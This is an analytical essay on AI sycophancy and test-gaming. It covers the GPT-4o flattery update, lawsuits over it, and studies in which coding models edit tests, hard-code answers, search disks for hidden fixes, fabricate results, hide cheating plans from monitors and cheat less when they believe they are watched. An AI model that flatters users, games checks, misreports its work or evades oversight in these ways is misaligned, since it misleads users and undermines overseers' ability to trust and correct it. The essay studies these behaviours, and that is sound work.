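| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the rise in flattering advice came when the models learned to imitate example replies. The largest later increase came in the stage after preference training, when OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

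The scores need careful interpretation because a model that picked opinions at random would side with the user about half the time, and the advice test counts emotional validation as sycophancy, even though a distressed person may need some. Still, final scores this high suggest that approval-seeking remains common in open models.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data. They found that shifting each model's internal activity along a certain direction made the model more or less sycophantic, and then measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example replies. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the behaviour.

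Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Pretrained models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training showed this behaviour. This conflicts with the high scores for pretrained models in the table. The most likely reason is that a pretrained model continues a text instead of holding a conversation, so its results depend heavily on how researchers set up the exchange and what they count as giving way. Both studies find the behaviour in models with further training.

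Neither result rules out ratings as a cause of approval-seeking in larger commercial systems. The models Yang and colleagues tested have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, and learned from stored comparisons rather than the reactions of live users. Ratings can also affect a model indirectly, because developers often train new models on example replies from existing ones. If an older model learned to flatter because raters liked it, a newer model that imitates its replies will pick up the flattery even without ratings of its own.

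Yang and colleagues argue that blaming preference training puts the fault on users' tastes, whereas their evidence points to the developers who choose the data and profit when flattered users keep coming back. This contrast is too sharp, because developers also decide to train on users' tastes, as OpenAI did in the spring of 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two accounts of what went wrong, the company explained that it had wanted to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks", but had relied too much on short-term feedback, and the model became overly supportive and insincere.

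The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI scores replies during training with several weighted reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

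The result went well beyond compliments. By OpenAI's description, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but OpenAI's release checks included no test for it.

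Managers had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few experienced people. They relied on the numbers because trial users had responded well, and OpenAI later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started returning users to an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of personality or honesty block a launch even when the metrics are good.

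These accounts come from a company defending itself in public, so they are better evidence of what it did than of what it wanted. But they include admissions that a purely self-serving account would have left out, most importantly that the company released the model despite warnings from its own testers.

### What OpenAI aimed at and what it foresaw

The doctrine of double effect sorts results into ends, means and foreseen side effects. On OpenAI's telling, the update sorts as follows.

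| Moment | Aim | Means | Foreseen, or easy to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the update | A personality that users would find more intuitive and effective | User ratings as an extra reward, with changes to memory and data | Some risk of sycophancy, but not the combined effect of the changes |
| Deciding to release it, after the testers' comments | To give everyone a version that trial users had liked | Release on the strength of the trial and the automated tests | Something wrong in the model's manner, which nobody had measured |
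| After the first weekend | To stop the flattery | A new system prompt, then the earlier version | Some loss of approval among people who had liked the update |

Flattery appears in the rows only as a risk that the company knew about in general and didn't measure, never as an aim or a means. That is less serious than intending flattery, but it is still a fault. In its published principles, OpenAI told the model not to be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues had reported a year and a half earlier that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A company that knows this and then adds people's ratings to the reward has a particular reason to test for flattery, just as a bomber who knows that people live near his target has a reason to find out how many.

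The release is harder to defend than the design because of the testers' comments. Before those comments, the company could say that all its measurements were favourable. Afterwards, it had a specific sign that they might be missing something, and it could have delayed the release by a week to find out. But the testers hadn't identified the problem as flattery, so going ahead doesn't show that managers knowingly accepted flattery in return for approval.

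"OpenAI" here also refers to several groups, whose intentions may have differed. The engineers who added the ratings may have wanted to catch bad answers, the managers who approved the release may have wanted a popular product, and the testers had doubts. It is possible that no one in these groups wanted the approval-seeking model they produced together.

### Did aiming at approval mean aiming at flattery?

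The table depends on separating approval from flattery. OpenAI wanted users to approve of its model, and flattery is one way to win approval, so calling the flattery a side effect may be artificial.

Philosophers illustrate this problem of closeness with a terror bomber who says he doesn't need the civilians to die, only for the enemy to believe they are dead until the war ends. He would be glad if they then turned out to be alive. Hardly anyone accepts this excuse, because he knows that in practice he can make them seem dead only by killing them.

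Approval and flattery are only loosely connected. People also approve of replies that are correct, quick or clearly written, and flattery can fail if the user notices it. A developer who aims at approval can expect some flattery without intending it, much as a pub landlord who aims at higher takings knows that some of the money will come from people who have already had too much to drink, but doesn't intend them to get drunk.

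A developer who discovers that flattery raises a chatbot's approval ratings can make it part of her plan by keeping it for that reason. Suppose a new version of the chatbot raises the share of replies that get a thumbs-up from 70% to 75%. The developer finds that clearer writing accounts for one of the five added points and agreement with users' mistakes for the other four. If she removes the agreement and accepts the one-point gain, the flattery was a side effect. If she keeps it because she wants the other four points, she is using flattery as a means, even if she never writes that down, because her plan now works only if users are taken in.

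A developer who suspects that her reward signal encourages flattery and deliberately avoids checking is harder to classify. She hasn't chosen flattery, but by not checking she gives up the chance to reject it. She can be almost as much to blame as a developer who intended it.

Shapira and colleagues describe a way to remove the flattery during training, so a developer has a practical choice about whether to keep it. To remove it, she would subtract just enough points from any reply that agrees with a user's false belief to keep agreement from rising above its earlier level. In the example where agreement led by 1 point, she would subtract 1 point. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that keep sycophancy from increasing, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and users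 often only hint at what they believe. The team hasn't tested its version, but it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies.

OpenAI doesn't report having measured, before the release, how much of the gain in approval came from flattery. Once it knew about the flattery, it withdrew a version that its trial users had liked. This suggests that it didn't want approval gained through flattery, but public complaints weaken this evidence because they gave OpenAI another reason to withdraw that version. Quietly removing a kind of flattery that nobody had complained about would be stronger evidence.

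OpenAI's remedy also addresses only part of the problem. The company announced that it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should discourage the worst replies, since someone who quits her job on a chatbot's bad advice may be unsatisfied six months later. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. If gentle, regular praise keeps people satisfied for years, rewarding satisfaction will train the model to give it, and the developer will face the same choice about whether to keep that behavior.

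### Lawsuits that allege deliberate design

Families and state governments accuse OpenAI of more than carelessness. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In the complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a lasting memory, humanlike mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy" to make people emotionally dependent on it and so dominate the market. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

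The complaint combines two accusations that are distinct under the doctrine of double effect. The Raines allege that OpenAI used flattery and dependence as means to commercial success, which would make both intended. They also allege that executives knew these features would endanger vulnerable users and released the model anyway. Even if that is true, the danger was a foreseen side effect, since OpenAI gained nothing from it.

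Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update. His parents' case therefore concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, so OpenAI can't answer it by pointing to one mistaken update that it quickly reversed. When OpenAI withdrew the update in April, it returned users to an earlier version of the same model.

OpenAI disputed the claims in a court filing in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that ChatGPT did not cause the death, that it had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not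 to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Nobody programmed the individual replies, so his remark is best read as claiming that OpenAI chose a design that made such replies likely. OpenAI's arguments are about what caused the death, so they don't settle whether the company wanted a chatbot that affirmed whatever users felt.

Seven more lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's release and limited its safety testing (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, 2025). California has since combined the pretrial work on suits from several counties into a single proceeding in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves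 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o. According to the Daily Journal, his estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his belief that people close to him were trying to kill him, and the plaintiffs cite its sycophancy. OpenAI asked for the case to wait for a related one in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, Courthouse News reports.

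On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence.

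Verdicts in these cases may not settle whose intention was involved. The Raines' main claims are negligence and strict product liability, and a plaintiff can win on either without proving that the company meant its product to flatter anyone. OpenAI could also win by showing that something else caused a death, without the court examining its reasons for the design. Internal records would be more informative. OpenAI resembles the developer in the thumbs-up example who kept her four points if staff found that agreement was producing the growth in use and managers kept it for that reason, but not if no one made that connection.

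### Would the flattery stop if approval were guaranteed?

The flattery might also be the system's own doing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which assumes that the model has an aim. Under the test Ward and colleagues propose, a chatbot flatters to win approval only if it would behave differently when approval was already guaranteed.

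None of the sycophancy studies described here included that test, and their evidence fits a habit at least as well as an aim.

After OpenAI made an emergency change to the system prompt, the same model flattered users less, so its flattery was not unconditional. But this doesn't show whether the flattery was a habit or served an aim, because an instruction can weaken a habit as easily as it can redirect an aim. The change also didn't hold approval constant.

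Yao and colleagues found that when a user's objection names a different answer, most of the models with further training give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A model that treated the objection as evidence should defend its firmer answers more often, so the finding counts against the idea that these models are reasonably changing their minds. The finding doesn't distinguish a habit of giving way from a wish to please, because someone who wanted only to please would also give way however sure they were.

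The pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time before anyone had rated the models' outputs. Those models had learned to continue text, and a text that opens with someone's beliefs usually continues in agreement with them, so the tendency can be explained without reference to approval. Later training could still have given the tendency a purpose, but researchers would need evidence from the finished model to show that it did.

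Approval-seeking may also be more than one thing. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations where a user put social pressure on a model. The replies looked so similar that a program reading only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from its 14th layer onwards. They also arose at different stages of processing. These results fit separate habits better than a single drive for approval, though a single drive could operate through several mechanisms, as a salesman may joke with one customer and sympathize with the next.

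The best evidence that a model aims for approval comes from coding, where late versions of o3 changed their behaviour to suit what they believed a grader rewarded. A model that can do this could also adjust its advice in the same way. But the grader in those experiments was OpenAI's, not the user. A chatbot might seek the approval of either one, or of neither.

Researchers could adapt the same method by training one copy of a chatbot on documents reporting that users give high ratings to blunt criticism, and another on documents reporting that users give high ratings to praise. Both sets would state that the developer wants accurate advice. Researchers would then show both copies the café owner's spreadsheet. If only the second copy praised her plan, the praise would depend on beliefs about approval. If both praised it equally, habit would be the better explanation.

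They could also tell the chatbot that the woman's rating is already final, and say it was five stars in one conversation and, as a control, one star in another. If the chatbot stopped praising her plan only after the five stars, it might just be reacting to the news that she was pleased. The kinds of sycophancy that Jain and colleagues separated might even give different results, which would mean that the same model flatters partly from habit and partly for approval.

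### Whether a flattering chatbot is doing its job

If the designers' intention determines a policy's purpose, the April version of GPT-4o malfunctioned, because OpenAI wanted a supportive and honest assistant and got an insincere one. The Raines apply the same standard but allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". They disagree with OpenAI about what the designers intended.

If selection determines a behaviour's function, that function depends on what training selected for, not on what OpenAI wanted. Where users' ratings rewarded agreement enough to outweigh the other signals, flattery did what training had selected it to do. Some of the model's flattery may instead have come from pretraining or from imitating example replies, where training selected for resemblance to a text rather than for anyone's approval. OpenAI also combined several reward signals, one of which had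 been limiting flattery. The combined reward favoured agreement in some conversations and candour in others, so "winning approval" is at best one of the functions the policy acquired.

The selection reading explains how a company could sincerely object to behaviour that its own reward had strengthened. To show that OpenAI intended the flattery, the plaintiffs need evidence of what its staff knew and wanted.

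The shaping view fits OpenAI's description of its methods, in which the mixture of reward signals "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". On this view, the new signal made agreeable replies more common, but that doesn't settle whether the model came to want approval. One or more habits would be enough to explain what researchers and OpenAI have reported about flattery so far. The shaping view doesn't excuse the developers, because if reward is a tool for producing behaviour, they have to check what it produced. OpenAI released the April update without a test for the behaviour its staff had been worrying about.

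## Whose intention lies behind test-gaming

Some people enjoy flattery and would choose a flattering chatbot again, but hardly anyone wants a program that works only on the examples used to test it. The programmer who asked for a delivery-charge function wanted it to work for every order, and the developers of her coding assistant presumably wanted that too. The developers' intention is therefore easier to identify here than in approval-seeking, which makes it more puzzling that models game tests so often.

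### Two programs with the same score

Suppose the shop charges £4 for a parcel of up to 2 kg and £1.50 for each further kilogram. The programmer explains this rule and supplies five tests, for parcels of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 kg, which should cost £4, £4, £5.50, £8.50 and £16. The assistant could apply the rule:

```python
def charge(kg):
    return 4 + 1.5 * max(0, kg - 2)
```

Or it could list the five tested weights and return 0 for any other:

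```python
def charge(kg):
    return {1: 4, 2: 4, 3: 5.5, 5: 8.5, 10: 16}.get(kg, 0)
```

Both functions pass all five tests, so a grader that runs only those tests gives them the same reward. For a 4 kg parcel, the rule gives the correct charge of £7 and the list gives nothing.

Suppose the programmer mistypes the last charge as £15. The correct function fails that test, while a list that copies her mistake passes all five. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, only the list is rewarded. Training on such tasks makes the policy more likely to write lists, even though the programmer described the rule perfectly.

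In the café case, the developers' intention was open to doubt, because they might have valued encouragement as well as honesty. Here the written rule determines which function is right, and the list can receive reward even if nobody likes it. The assistant can usually restate the rule too, so it is less likely to have misunderstood.

### Tests that only cheating can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used mistakes like the mistyped £15 to measure cheating. They had a language model alter the tests for tasks from two established collections so that the tests contradicted the written task. In one version a single expected value was wrong, and in the other the tests required two incompatible results. They told the models to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to change the tests or tailor their code to them. A model could pass only by ignoring those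 instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-repair tasks when one value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming problems with one wrong test value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests or wrote special cases like the list of parcel weights. Others created an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with, or tracked how often the test called a function so that the function could return a different result for the same input the second time.

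The prompt's wording made a large difference on the self-contained problems with contradictory tests. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of them and o3 on 33%. When the prompt only told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, both cheated on more than 85%. Both rates stayed above 85% when the prompt also ordered them to pass all the tests, so the models didn't need that order to treat passing as the task. Cheating under the looser prompts was partly excusable, because a programmer who supplies tests normally wants her code to pass them. That excuse doesn't apply to the contradictory repair tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 54% despite strict instructions.

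METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported similar behaviour in June 2025. According to NIST, the US standards agency, METR's researchers saw models modify tests or scoring code and obtain answers meant for checking their work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the AI safety institute MIRI, reproduces part of METR's comparison of prompts. METR found reward hacking in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when it asked models to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

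METR also asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no all ten times. So o3 could recognise, at least when asked, that the user wanted something else. It may not have had this in mind while it was cheating, just as a person may realise that a remark was rude only when asked about it later.

### Cheating in 2026

METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either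 figure reliable. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, so o3's admission in 2025 was not typical of later models.

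In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models would look for an answer that wasn't there. He gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, after blocking the internet and removing every later version of the code. Nearly all searched for the official fix, first in the project's history, then in the internal storage of its version-control system, and finally across the rest of the disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only suspicious search was one that Gui considers ordinary engineering for that task.

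Some of these searches may not count as cheating. An engineer who finds that a project has already fixed a bug would normally use the fix, and might be surprised if anyone objected. Searching the whole disk for hidden tests is harder to defend.

Gui found that models searched more on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that they cheated more on the altered versions of easier ones. The two results are compatible. Gui's tasks had honest solutions, and models tended to search when their own attempts stalled. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* had none, so difficulty mainly affected how much a model had to understand before it could cheat.

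Rates of test-gaming now differ widely between models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the safety firm Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios several times each. The firm found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. If these figures reflect how the models behave in ordinary use, developers can train capable coding models that rarely cheat.

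### What a written plan shows

The reasoning that models write before they act sometimes includes a plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that such plans were often explicit enough for a weaker model to detect. But when the researchers penalized the plans heavily in training, models learned to keep them out of their reasoning while continuing to cheat. The absence of a plan is therefore poor evidence of honesty if developers have trained the model on its written reasoning. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train Sol this way.

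A plan is better evidence when the model needs it to do the job. METR (2025) gave models clues and found that when a model couldn't use a clue without written reasoning, the reasoning almost always showed that it was using one. A model can list five parcel weights without a plan, so the absence of one tells us little. A long search through a computer does need one, because the model has to keep track of where it has looked and decide where to look next.

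In one of Gui's examples, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on a timing fault in Linux. The model wrote that benchmarks often copy a project as it stood before the fix, so the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. It searched there, then tried the internet, then looked for a second copy of the source code elsewhere on the machine. It wrote its guesses before it acted, and they explain the order of the searches, so it is hard to dismiss them as commentary added to a habit.

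This is good evidence that the model intended to find the fix, at least in Ward and colleagues' sense of intention, but much weaker evidence of why. The fix may have been a means of passing hidden tests or of repairing the fault as quickly as possible, or the model may have had no further aim. After every search had failed, it wrote that it would "follow the user's explicit request" and settled on a plan.

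Models also give reasons that disguise what they are doing, possibly even from themselves. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop database software from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Opus wrote code that passed the test and said this kept the software compatible with older programs. Another model, used to check for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. If Opus believed its explanation, it satisfied a faulty test without intending to cheat.

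AISI reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. This could mean that they cheated from habit, or that they had learned not to write such things down. Attempts at concealment are more informative. METR mentions incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, which makes little sense unless the model expected somebody to object. These incidents show what the model expected from its overseers, but not why it misbehaved.

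### If the tests were certain to pass

Suppose the assistant learns, before it starts on the delivery charges, that the grader will record a pass whatever it submits. Under the test Ward and colleagues propose, what it does next would help to show why it cheats. If it writes the general rule, it had been cheating to pass, and it has some other reason to do the task properly. If it submits an empty file, passing was probably its only reason for working. If it still writes the list of five weights, habit is the most likely explanation, since it no longer needs the list to pass. Højmark and colleagues predict that a reward-seeking model would direct its effort elsewhere once it believed the tests no longer determined its reward.

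I know of no study that has done exactly this, but several experiments changed how much a model needed to pass. Zhong and colleagues let models submit a short message asking for human help, which ended the run immediately. On the contradictory repair tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. So neither model was usually trying to pass by any means available. Without this option, they had to keep working after each failure, up to a fixed number of turns, so they may have cheated partly to end the run acceptably. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

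*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports a similar result outside programming. In one task, a model must complete several pieces of written work, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the checking program looks only at the format of the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. When the researchers told models to skip anything they couldn't solve, such inventions fell below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%. The models apparently had no fixed tendency to invent answers, and did so when leaving a gap didn't seem to be allowed.

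Some cheating seems to serve no purpose. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as hacking, and its figures include runs in which the model edited those files and still produced a correct answer. If a correct program would have passed anyway, the edit gained nothing. The model may have made the edit out of habit, or in case its program was wrong.

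Another way to separate habit from purpose is to vary how long a model thinks. More reasoning should reduce cheating if it is an impulse that reflection corrects, and increase it if it depends on planning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six gamed their tasks more at the high setting, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. But the two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, when they didn't reason at all, so their cheating seems to come partly from impulse and partly from planning.

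The newest evidence concerns models' beliefs about being watched. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The line didn't change the work or the way to cheat, so a rigid habit of cheating should have persisted, as it largely did in Fable 5.1.

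These results are tentative and come from one task, and the added line may simply have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave well. But they make low cheating rates harder to interpret. peralice found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the other tasks but sometimes misreported the numbers its own code used. METR warned in its report on Sol that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might have learned to avoid detection.

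### Developers who know their tests are faulty

A hypothetical developer has 10,000 coding tasks for training. She checks 500 and finds that 10 have tests that reject correct programs, which suggests that about 200 of the 10,000 do. On those tasks, the model gets full reward for gaming the tests and none for honest work. She wants a model that writes good programs, but she trains on all 10,000 because checking the rest would take months.

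Under the doctrine of double effect, the developer foresees the gaming but does not intend it, because her plan does not need it. Her plan would go better if her model never passed any of the 200 faulty tests. Still, the gaming is in one way closer to what she chose than flattery was to OpenAI's wish for approval, because people can approve of honest answers, whereas only a wrong program can pass a wrong test.

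She still has to keep the gaming to a minimum. She can at least remove the 10 tasks she knows about, which would take almost no effort. Leaving them in would be harder to justify than risking the unknown 190.

A developer who never checks any tests is negligent instead. She doesn't foresee gaming in her own model, but she could have, particularly after METR, Baker et al. and Zhong et al. published their findings in 2025. She has a further reason to look if she trains her model for reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian et al. compared four pairs of open models before and after such training. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. In coding tasks, the average increase was 301%.

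Gaming a test, like flattery, becomes a means to a developer's end if she keeps it to get better results. Suppose her company advertises the length of task its model can complete. METR's two estimates for Sol were so far apart that a company could gain a great deal by leaving loopholes open in its own tests and counting every pass. Its plan would then depend on the model cheating. Nothing METR reports suggests that OpenAI did this, and METR's standard method counts cheating as failure.

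Companies' responses to faulty tests are better evidence of their intentions than their expressions of regret. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Baker and colleagues repeatedly patched training environments when they found models exploiting them. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote special cases for tests partly because its training had rewarded them. Its later models Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less in *ImpossibleBench*, though Opus 4.1 still cheated on half of the contradictory repair tasks. Anthropic seems to be trying to remove a side effect of training, which is taking more than one generation of models.

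Training on tests that a developer knows to be exploitable can even be a precaution. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic foresaw that their models would game tests and accepted some gaming, but they told the models that reward hacking was allowed so that it wouldn't spread into worse behaviour. A developer who leaves the same loopholes in place and says nothing to the model can't defend the training in this way.

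OpenAI knew about GPT-5.6's cheating before most users could encounter it. R&D World reports that OpenAI's own documentation acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". OpenAI also monitored the model's use inside the company and told METR about incidents, which METR found reassuring. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions for them. OpenAI therefore released a model that it knew would sometimes cheat, but users could at least read about this drawback, which they couldn't with the flattery of April 2025.

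Without seeing the training tasks, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did enough beforehand to reduce the cheating. The fixes that Zhong and colleagues tested suggest that developers can reduce cheating without losing much performance. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but made models worse at ordinary tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests preserved their performance, although they could still write special cases. Letting models ask for help reduced performance relatively little and prevented most of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

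### Malfunction, selection and habit

A coding assistant that writes a program to return five stored charges has malfunctioned by the standard of its designers' intentions, but the designers share the blame if faulty training tests rewarded such programs.

Applying the selection version of the purpose view requires a record of the model's training. Anthropic's explanation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides part of that record for one model. If training preserved the habit of writing special cases because it earned reward, then writing them became one of the model's functions. It is less certain whether the same is true of the models Gui tested. He thinks they learned to search for answers in training tasks that accidentally contained them, but he didn't have access to that training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell how much gaming came from rewarded cheats and how much from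 the general style of reasoning that training encourages.

On the shaping view, a faulty test strengthens whatever produced the passing program, which could be a coding habit, a way of thinking about tests or a wish to pass them. This explains how cheating can continue where it earns no reward, as in Gui's sealed environment. It also means the same faulty tests could leave one model with a habit and another with an aim, so the answer to whose intention lies behind test-gaming may differ between models.

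Gui argues that the searching is a "learned shortcut", not a sign of intelligence. On this account, neither the developers nor the model intended it. The developers wanted working repairs and overlooked the answers left in the training tasks. The model learned a routine that runs when legitimate attempts stall, much as someone who has moved a kitchen bin keeps dropping rubbish in its old spot. Gui noticed that different models used similar sequences of commands, as might happen if each had learned the same routine from the same kind of flawed task.

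I think *ImpossibleBench* supports this account more strongly. On the contradictory repair tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1. A model intent on passing should have switched to writing special cases for the tests, which was still possible. If Opus 4.1 mostly didn't, its cheating was closer to a habit of editing tests than to a plan for passing them.

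The same account fits OpenAI's models less well. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods of cheating, each at least 14% of the time, and usually stopped cheating when they could ask for help instead. DeepSeek's model guessed how its task had been built and changed its search when the guess failed. A habit can be complicated, but the more a model varies its methods to suit the obstacle, the less we gain by calling its behavior a habit. There is reason to ascribe to these models an intention at least to obtain an answer or a pass as a means to some further end, even though their developers didn't share it.
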